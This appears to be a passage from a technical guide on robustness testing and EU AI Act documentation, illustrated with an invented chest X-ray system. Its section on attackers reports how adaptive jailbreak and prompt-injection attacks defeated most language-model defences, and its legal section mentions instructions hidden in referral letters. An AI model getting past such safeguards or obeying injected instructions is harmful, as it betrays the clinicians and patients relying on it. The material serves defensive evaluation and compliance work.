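| Test | What changes | What a result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption suite | Noise, blur or typing errors at set severities | How performance falls as a known change grows | Changes that nobody simulated |
| Field data from a new site | Everything that differs between the sites | Performance at that site | The cause of a drop, and other sites |
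| Fault injection | Crashes, delays, wrong data | Whether the system detects a fault and recovers | Other faults, and how often faults occur |
| Attack testing | Inputs that testers design to cause errors | That a weakness exists | Whether other weaknesses exist |

Corruption suites are easy to run and repeat, but they may not predict robustness under real conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that some artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones better than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) showed that carefully selected corruptions predict it much better than the existing suites. Neither result comes from X-rays, so the provider needs some field data to check that its chosen corruptions resemble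 those in hospital images.

Field data are more realistic but harder to interpret. When Chapagai and colleagues tested one classifier on images from Hanoi instead of the US National Institutes of Health, its average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, although the model had not improved. The score probably rose because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the American ones from written reports. Rare conditions also make field data hard to interpret. For example, only 16 of the 720 Stanford images showed a collapsed lung.

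Fault injection lets engineers test a measure against events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between language-model agents, explains. The results depend on which faults the engineers choose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) matched its faults to incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that connects models to tools, and made some faults permanent and others temporary. *TreeFI* (2026), which simulates hardware errors in neural networks, flips one bit at a time, although real faults can flip several.

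*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests agents using the same random seeds for faults with every method it compares, which allows a paired analysis. It applies the fault rate to each step, so longer tasks meet more faults. At a rate of 30%, a five-step task has an 83% chance of at least one fault. The paper also tests separately for tool outputs that are wrong but plausible. These trigger no error message, so a system that recovers from every crash may still accept them.

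### Statistical measures in draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is a draft companion to the standard on formal methods and covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC closed voting on it in April 2026, and the final text may differ. The draft describes five families of measures.

| Family | What it measures | How to use the result |
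|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between results under normal and changed conditions | Pass or fail |
| Targeted test | The share of cases in which the system responds wrongly to a known change | Pass or fail |
| Separability | An estimate of the smallest change that would alter a decision | Only to compare models |
| Statistical reliability | The estimated probability that the system violates a robustness property | Pass or fail |
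| Curvature | How simple a shape the model's outputs form | Only to compare models |

For the three pass-or-fail families, the provider has to set and justify the threshold before the assessment. The police-report test belongs to the targeted family. It uses pairs of inputs that should differ in only one respect, whereas a performance drop is usually measured by comparing results on two separate datasets, such as images from an old and a new scanner. The draft requires providers to test each disturbance separately where possible, and to test meaningful combinations. It also recommends rechecking the thresholds if deployment changes the numerical precision.

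A model can be confidently wrong, like the surgical classifier described earlier, which was more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Under statistical reliability, the draft treats low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on few answers, as a sign of robustness. Entropy measures only how sure the model is, so the provider still needs to check the model's answers against correct ones.

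### How many cases are enough

Suppose the X-ray system detects 94 of 100 urgent cases in one test and 282 of 300 in another. Both rates are 94%, but chance affects the smaller test more. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The lower end of one common version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

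where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

| Detected | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Lower end reaches 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 87.5% to 97.2% | No |
| 282 of 300 | 94% | 90.7% to 96.2% | Yes |

Only the second result meets a 90% criterion that allows for chance. The first meets it on the observed rate but not at the lower end of the uncertainty range, so the provider has to say in advance which of the two the criterion applies to.

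Even 300 cases may be too few. The system must detect at least 281 of them for the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 90%, and a system with a true detection rate of 94% would detect fewer than that about a third of the time. The Stanford data has only 16 collapsed lungs, so no result could reach 90%, since even detecting all 16 gives a lower end of 81%.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 images come from 60 patients with five images each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases is

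300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100.

The lower end is then back at about 87.5%.

When a test produces no failures, a simpler calculation gives the highest plausible failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three". The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in n trials raises it to about 4.7/n.

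### Leaks, late thresholds and averages

A large sample doesn't help if the model has already learned from part of it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 urgent test images come from patients who also appear in the training data. If the model detects 99% of those and 88% of the rest, it scores 90.2% and appears to meet the criterion. Dividing the data by patient instead of by image, as Chapagai and colleagues did, prevents this overlap. For data recorded over time, Windmann and colleagues advise training on earlier records and testing on later ones, with a gap between the two sets because neighbouring records resemble each other.

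Leakage can also happen when engineers test repeatedly on the same images. In AESIA's sixth step, the provider improves the system and tests it again until it reaches the goal. This is sensible for development, but reusing the test images makes a lucky pass more likely. A system with a true detection rate of exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of detecting at least 281 of 300 cases. If 20 versions each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one pass would be about 30%. The provider should develop on one set of images and keep another for the final decision.

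If a provider chooses an acceptance criterion after seeing the results, almost any system can pass it, so it doesn't test the measure. Engineers may well notice something unexpected in the results that they want to follow up. Chapagai and colleagues did this when they refitted their error detectors at each hospital, and they labelled that analysis exploratory. A provider can also label such an analysis exploratory, and then confirm the finding on new data.

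Averages can hide harm to a group. The invented noise training raised detection from 84% to 94%, but the gain might divide like this:

| Scanner type | Noisy urgent images | Detected without the measure | Detected with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 240 | 198 (82.5%) | 234 (97.5%) |
| Portable | 60 | 54 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
| All | 300 | 252 (84%) | 282 (94%) |

With only 60 portable images, the drop from 54 to 48 could be due to chance. But the 95% interval for 48 of 60 is 68% to 88%, which is good evidence that the finished system misses the 90% criterion for patients on portable scanners.

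Rafferty and Rajan found that chest X-ray models did worse on age and sex groups with few examples in the data. Chapagai and colleagues found that one model's heatmaps were, on average, as concentrated on the chest at Stanford as at the original hospital, but were less concentrated there for five of six individual findings. This difference did not show in the average because the two hospitals had different mixes of findings.

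### Attackers who choose the input

The Wilson interval and the rule of three are valid only if future cases arise in the same way as the test cases. If 3,000 random noise patterns cause no failure, at most about 0.1% of such patterns are likely to cause one. But if even one pattern in a billion changes the label, an attacker can search for it and use it every time, so the failure rate on the attacker's images can be 100%. An attack test that finds no such pattern doesn't prove that none exists, whereas a formal proof can show that no change within a stated range alters the label.

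The result of an attack test depends on how hard the testers tried. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that passed a fixed set of attacks and then failed against an adaptive attack, which is one tailored to the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed all ten methods they examined for detecting manipulated images.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them hid or scrambled the gradient that attack software follows. Harmful changes to the input still existed, and new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training, which doesn't depend on hiding the gradient, held up much better.

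Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack test has gone wrong, and an assessor can look for them in a provider's results:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with full access;
- random search finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed;
- the attack doesn't reach 100% success even when the testers allow changes of any size.

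By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences that they selected. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic attack can replace tailoring the attack to the defence.

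The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. Automated attacks succeeded in 69% of a subset of the scenarios, and human attackers collectively succeeded in all of that subset.

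These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the defences were tested in different ways. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and they still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for several of the same defences. On one small model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another model the gap was 11.5 points. The two papers used different models and attacks, which may explain why their results differ.

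Adversarial training can survive adaptive attacks, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), its protection doesn't carry over to kinds of attack that the training did not cover.

The draft ISO/IEC standard suggests measuring adversarial robustness with established methods such as projected gradient descent. These methods give a useful baseline for comparing models, but relying on them alone was the mistake behind many of the broken defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends starting with a precise threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. Testers should know how the defence works and attack the complete system. They should also report accuracy without an attack, and check that the attack they adapted to the defence does better than every other attack they tried. If it doesn't, they probably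 haven't adapted it well enough.

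## What laws and standards require providers to document

Providers largely choose their own tests, but the EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, will soon require them to record those tests. Its robustness rules apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, if the AI is the product or a safety component of it and the product needs an outside assessment.

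The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did not change the text of Article 15, which covers robustness, or Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. That documentation is the file of descriptions, test reports and plans that a provider keeps for assessment.

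### Faults and attacks in Article 15

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

Article 15(4) requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These can include redundancy, such as a second server, but redundancy is not required. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops.

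The article does not mention distribution shift, so a provider has to infer that it applies to a change such as a new scanner. A new scanner is arguably an "inconsistency" in the system's surroundings, and it could certainly prevent the system from performing consistently.

Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

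Legal scholars distinguish robustness from cybersecurity in different ways. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) treat problems with unintentional causes as a matter of robustness and those with intentional causes as a matter of cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) extends "robustness" to a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or outsiders deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

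The difference could matter for the invented X-ray provider's assistant. Article 15(5) clearly covers an outsider who hides an instruction in a referral letter. It may not cover a radiologist who uses prompts to make the assistant break its rules, because the radiologist is an authorised user. On the narrower reading, Article 15(4) would not cover this manipulation either, because it is deliberate. The narrower reading fits the words "errors, faults or inconsistencies" better, but the broader one leaves fewer attacks uncovered.

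The classification can also affect how a provider shows compliance. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but the provider must still show separately that it meets the robustness requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, so the X-ray provider could not show compliance this way.

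### What the file must contain

Article 15 contains little about documentation. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in it, and classifies six as concerning AI-specific risks, one as a process duty and one as a documentation duty. The main documentation duties are in Article 11 and Annex IV.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write a technical file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system complies with the Act and be clear enough for authorities and outside assessors to check. For a medical device, the provider writes a single file that covers both the AI Act and medical-device law.

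The table shows the parts of the European Commission's *Annex IV* that bear most directly on robustness.

| Item | Required content | Example from the invented X-ray file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, version, software and hardware | The release and processor used in the tests |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including other companies' models and tools | The language model behind the assistant |
| 2(b) | Design choices, assumptions and trade-offs | Why the provider accepted slightly lower detection on clean images |
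| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data | Hospitals, scanners and reasons for removing images |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | The permitted range for the decision threshold |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, data and metrics; test logs; all test reports, dated and signed | Detection by noise level and scanner |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Checksums and limits on the assistant's permissions |
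| 3 | Limitations, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable harms, input specifications | Known weakness on portable scanners |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why missed urgent cases count for more than false alarms |
| 5 | The risk management system | How the provider identified noise as a risk |
| 6 | Relevant changes during the system's life | A log of updates |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of the solutions used | The provider's own test method |
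| 9 | The monitoring system and plan | Alarm levels and responses |

Item 2(g) is the most useful to an assessor. It covers "all test reports", so a provider cannot include only the tests that went well, and a named person must sign each report.

Items 3 and 4 leave gaps. Item 3 requires providers to report accuracy for specific groups of people, but not robustness. A provider could report accuracy for older patients on clear images without showing how image noise affects it. Item 4 requires reasons for the metrics but not for the thresholds. Article 9 of the Act partly fills this second gap by requiring providers to test against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but providers still choose the threshold values.

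The deployer sees only part of this material. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

Smaller firms may present the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", broadly firms with fewer than 750 staff. The Commission must create a form for these firms, and outside assessors must accept it. The form can shorten the file, but the firm still has to show that its system satisfies Article 15.

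A provider that builds on another company's technology may also need evidence from that company. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a model or component commits to giving the provider the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The exemption for free, open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, a breach can lead to a fine. In principle, such an agreement would give the X-ray provider the evidence it needs about the language model its assistant runs on, though a small company may struggle to negotiate these terms with a large AI developer.

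### Who assesses the system, and from when

The Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to carry out these assessments.

| System | Who assesses it before release | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
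| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the last group and under its own product law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

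The delay in writing standards affects who assesses an AI system, because no harmonised standards or substitute rules from the Commission yet cover robustness. The provider of a biometric system cannot assess it alone if no harmonised standards cover the requirements. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may now do so only if harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute rules cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

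Medical-device law normally requires a notified body for software that informs a diagnosis, so the X-ray provider would need one. The same body would check the AI requirements as part of its device assessment. The Omnibus also introduced codes for the types of AI that a body may assess. Image-processing software and generative AI have different codes, so if the provider added a language-model assistant, it could need a body that holds both. Bodies that already work under product law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

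The X-ray system might belong to both groups, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. In that case the provider follows the product procedure. The amendment that sets this rule does not specify which starting date applies, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier one.

Two provisions could reduce what the X-ray provider has to do. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching AI Act requirements, including those in Article 15. The second provision lets a provider that lawfully sells even one unit before the starting date keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until the design changes significantly. An X-ray system released in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without an AI Act file. This gives the provider a reason to put off any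 robustness improvement that would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The provider must keep the file for ten years, regardless of who assessed the system, and hand it over if a national authority makes a reasoned request. Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can also examine the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Misleading answers can lead to fines. If companies in the same group built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system instead.

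### The state of European standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, authorities would then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, so publishing a standard does not by itself create the presumption.

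The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards and the extended August 2025 deadline. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard had been published and the rest were still in development. The table shows the three most relevant here.

| Standard | Subject | Position in autumn 2026 |
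|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July and cited in October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, out for comment since May |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first of these standards, on 30 July. Its citation appeared in October, which some sources mistakenly give as the publication date. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation took effect on 14 October.

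EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management. The October 2025 draft, which iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces in part, has clauses on validation, product documentation, changes and monitoring after release. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to have compliant quality management, but this presumption doesn't extend to the robustness of its AI systems.

The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, is more specific about tests. The contents list on iTeh includes resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A separate chapter covers documentation. Publication is listed for January 2027, and the text may change before then.

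Work on the robustness standard is furthest behind. Earlier plans covered robustness alongside accuracy in prEN 18229-2, and guidance that still cites that document for robustness is out of date. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists robustness as a separate Part 5, begun on 4 August 2026. Providers can therefore already read a detailed draft about attacks, but nothing comparable about the faults and shifts in Article 15(4), which are a more common problem than attacks in hospitals.

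EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to go out for comment by about December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard before the Annex III rules begin. That would be only four months after the project started, so providers should plan to write their first files without the standard.

Providers can still use other standards, such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 on formal methods, and list them under item 7 of Annex IV to the AI Act. These standards can make a test method more credible, but they give no presumption of conformity. A standard adopted as a European document gives that presumption only if the Commission also cites it for the AI Act.

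### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Punzi and colleagues turned the Act into a checklist for recruitment systems. One of the questions on it is "To what numerical threshold does the appropriate level of robustness correspond?" Neither Article 15 nor any harmonised standard sets such a threshold.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that this leaves providers too much room for arbitrary choices, and that general standards will not fix it. They compare two studies of neural networks used to detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers used six kinds of attack to test a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, another team trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in Chinese chest X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both teams were studying robustness, but the results of one study would be almost no help in answering the other's question.

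EU bodies have given mixed guidance on how detailed the standards should be. In a report, the Commission's research centre favours a small number of general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, but expects the general ones to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies leaves more room for detail. It allows specifications for particular uses and requires at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them.

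Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system:

1. General standards set the principles, the vocabulary and the minimum evidence.
2. Standards for each domain list the disturbances that matter there, their causes and possible remedies.
3. A public repository, which the standards bodies maintain, links those risks to current tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers can propose new methods and report their experience.
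4. Supervised test environments, which the Act calls sandboxes, are adapted to particular sectors.

For chest X-rays, the second layer might require tests on low-dose images and images from portable scanners. A provider would then be unable to claim robustness after testing only on mildly blurred images.

There is also a good case for flexibility. According to the cybersecurity draft, techniques are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. A fixed list could force providers to run outdated attacks, and the history of broken defences shows how quickly attacks can become outdated. A single detection threshold would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

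The layered proposal also has a practical weakness. The standards bodies have not yet finished the general layer, and standards for every domain would need many more expert committees. The repository could offer advice sooner, but that advice would only be informative and carry no presumption of conformity.

A workable compromise would be to let providers set the threshold but standardise how they justify it. A domain standard could name the disturbances to test and require providers to base the threshold on the harm from each type of error. Assessors would still have to use judgement, but they would be examining the same kinds of evidence.

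Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly allowed more time. The two criticisms are compatible, since a vague requirement may lead a cautious company to pay for far more tests than it needs and a careless one to run very few.

### General-purpose models

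Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the X-ray assistant. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be in this category. Nolte and colleagues find legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions for these models as well as in Article 15.

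A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a Model Report before they release such a model. The report describes the model and its behavior, the results of risk evaluations, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Safeguards must be robust "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks or further training that removes refusals. The developer must update the report if its reasons for accepting the remaining risk no longer hold.

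The Model Report resembles an Annex IV file, but it concerns large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, not hidden instructions in referral letters. The X-ray provider may not see the full report, because developers only have to publish a summary, and only if doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. Following the code gives no presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models.

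### Rules in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of Annex IV. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", which is more realistic than the "any circumstances" of the international standards on neural networks. It recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, evaluate security and resilience, and record the limits of generalising results beyond the conditions of development. Like the AI Act, it lets organisations set the thresholds.

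Three states have binding laws for developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the main duties.

| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
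| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of such developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An independent auditor can check whether a company has followed its published framework.

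None of these three laws would apply to the X-ray provider itself, but they could give it more information about the company that supplies its language model.

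## Writing the robustness documentation

No European standard yet sets out how to present robustness evidence, so each provider has to organise its own file. A provider could cover everything in Annex IV in separate reports without showing which test supports which statement. The parts of the file need to refer to one another, so that a reader can start from a possible failure and find the measure against it, the test of that measure and the result.

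### The parts of the file

The provider of the invented X-ray system could write its file in the order below and number the entries so that it can cite them in other parts of the file.

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Operating range | Frontal chest X-rays of adults from six declared scanner models, fixed or portable |
| Foreseeable failures | F4: poor image quality hides the signs of an urgent condition |
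| Claims | C2: the system detects at least 90% of the urgent cases it decides, and refers at most 12% of urgent cases |
| Measures | M3: image-quality check |
| Test reports | T9: comparison with and without the check |
| Remaining weaknesses | W2: low detection on portable scanners |
| Monitoring | Referral rate for each scanner, every week |
| Change history | Version 2.4: threshold of the check raised from 0.35 to 0.40, all tests repeated |

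The list of failures takes the most thought. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend estimating, for each expected disturbance, how often and how strongly it occurs, how likely it is to cause an error, and what damage could follow. The provider then sets an "application boundary", the level of disturbance up to which the model should give correct answers. Beyond that level, the system should intercept the input. For example, the model should label a slightly grainy X-ray correctly, but the system should send an unreadable one to a radiologist. The provider has to test these two behaviours separately, because intercepting unreadable X-rays doesn't show that the model labels grainy ones correctly.

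Numbering also exposes gaps. If no measure addresses F4, the provider needs a written reason for accepting the risk. If a measure addresses no failure on the list, either the list is incomplete or the measure is unnecessary.

The section on weaknesses should still list those that engineers have fixed. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised ships mainly by the wave pattern on the water. Its developers found this with a heatmap and retrained the model on images with more varied waves. Without a record of the problem, a later team might not think to check for it after the next retraining.

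Even the operating range is hard to define for the system's language-model assistant because, as Mock and colleagues note, a general-purpose model has too many possible inputs to list. The provider can still describe the inputs to its own product, such as typed English referral letters of up to five pages.

### A completed record

Each measure gets one record, and every record has the same twelve fields. The image-quality check scores every X-ray and refers those with low scores. All figures below are invented.

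| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the classifier from deciding on images that are too poor to read |
| Failure addressed | F4 |
| Location | Software before the model, between the format check and the contrast adjustment |
| Mechanism | Scores noise, blur and contrast from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and refers the image if the lowest score is below the threshold; a radiologist should read it within 15 minutes |
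| Settings | Threshold 0.40, which engineers chose on 1,200 development images and fixed before the test |
| Dependencies | Image-reading library 5.2; the pixel format in the file's header; a radiologist on duty |
| Test | T9: 326 urgent and 2,000 non-urgent images, one per patient, from all six scanner models |
| Result | Without the check: 297 of 326 urgent cases detected (91.1%; 95% interval 87.5% to 93.7%). With it: 26 of 326 referred (8.0%; 5.5% to 11.4%), and 282 of the other 300 detected (94.0%; 90.7% to 96.2%). False alarms: 186 of the 1,860 non-urgent images decided (10.0%; limit 15%) |
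| Known limits | Does not stop clear images from unfamiliar scanners. Detection among decided cases: 234 of 240 on fixed scanners, 48 of 60 on portable ones |
| Side effects | Refers 140 of 2,000 non-urgent images (7%). Refers 18 of 78 urgent portable images (23%) but 8 of 248 fixed ones (3%). Adds 0.2 seconds per image |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for image preparation, by name |
| Version | Check 1.3, in product version 2.4 |

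The criterion applies to the lower end of the interval, so the system fails without the check and narrowly passes with it. With 280 detections instead of 282, the lower end would have been below 90%.

### Why the referral rate belongs next to the result

The classifier is the same in both tests. Its detection rate rose because the check removed 26 difficult images from the count. The classifier would have missed 11 of those 26 (42%), compared with 18 of the 300 it decided (6%). Referring 26 images at random would have removed only about two misses, so the check identifies images that the classifier is more likely to get wrong.

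As with any abstention rule, the provider has to report the detection rate together with the referral rate. Reporting only the 94% detection rate would hide the extra work for radiologists. At a hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day, a 7% referral rate for non-urgent images means about 35 extra readings that a radiologist has to do promptly.

Whether the check helps patients depends on whether radiologists read the 26 referred cases in time. If they read all of them in time, 308 of the 326 urgent patients (94.5%) get prompt attention. If they read none in time, only 282 do (86.5%), fewer than the 297 the classifier would have flagged without the check. Radiologists have to read at least 16 of the 26 in time for the check to improve on 297. The record contains no evidence of how many they read in time, because test T9 ended when the system made the referral.

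It also doesn't prove that the same threshold suits a seventh scanner model, or that the check would stop a deliberately altered image.

A vague entry for the same measure might read, "Advanced image-quality control ensures robust performance (94%)." The number is correct, but the entry would be equally true of a system that referred nine images in ten. It omits what the 94% measures, how many cases it comes from, and which version produced it. If an engineer changes the threshold to 0.50, the detailed record becomes visibly wrong and someone has to correct it, but nothing in the vague entry shows that it needs updating.

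### Existing formats

A provider does not have to invent all of this. Several organisations have published formats, but they were written for different purposes.

| Format | What it offers | What the X-ray provider would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA's minimum contents | A checklist for robustness under the AI Act | The structure, and a link from each measure to its test |
| Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog | Detailed questions, from the list of disturbances to the tests | Numerical thresholds |
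| Industrial AI Robustness Card | A short form together with a method of measurement | Attacks, and the system around the model |
| Model card | A brief summary of a model's scope, intended use and limitations | The methods and most of the evidence |

AESIA asks for some items that providers easily forget, such as the permitted range of every adjustable setting and the expected response time. It also asks providers to update the documentation after any relevant change in the operating context, even if the model is the same, and to explain trade-offs, for example between robustness and privacy. Its advice on certification is weaker because it suggests considering ethical licences such as the Hippocratic License, which restrict what people may do with software but don't show whether it is robust.

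The catalogue, which Poretschkin and colleagues wrote at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, requires providers to justify the target range for each disturbance and to document every requirement they meet only partly. It spreads related measures over several chapters. Training on noisy images comes under robustness, checking image quality under intercepting errors, and adding a spare sensor under safety and security. This keeps different kinds of evidence separate, but a provider needs cross-references to show how the three measures together address one failure.

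Windmann and colleagues criticise model cards, introduced in 2019, for specifying what to document but not how to measure it. Two providers could therefore fill in the same field with results from tests that aren't comparable. The researchers' own Robustness Card comes with test instructions, including how to choose stress scenarios. They tried it on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. Most of the effort went into organising the data and scenarios, after which software could generate the card, including a machine-readable version. The card covers measurements over time, not images, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't sufficient by itself for a high-risk system.

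For the X-ray system, the catalogue is the best source of questions, and AESIA's list is a useful final check. A model card could be the first page.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. It gives readers a reason to believe the overall conclusion, which completed forms alone may not do. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as material that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

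An assurance case for poor image quality in the invented X-ray system might look like this:

- **Main claim:** On both fixed and portable scanners, at least 90% of urgent cases reach a radiologist in time, even when some images are poor.
- **Argument:** The system either decides on an image or refers it. If at least 90% of the urgent cases on each route reach a radiologist in time, so do at least 90% overall.
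  - **Decided images:** The classifier flags at least 90% of urgent cases on both scanner types, and radiologists open flagged images in time. *Evidence:* test T9 for the flags; hospital reading times for the rest.
  - **Referred images:** Radiologists read at least 90% of urgent referrals within 15 minutes. *Evidence:* none yet.
  - **Version:** Hospitals run the product that the provider tested. *Evidence:* checksums of the installed files.

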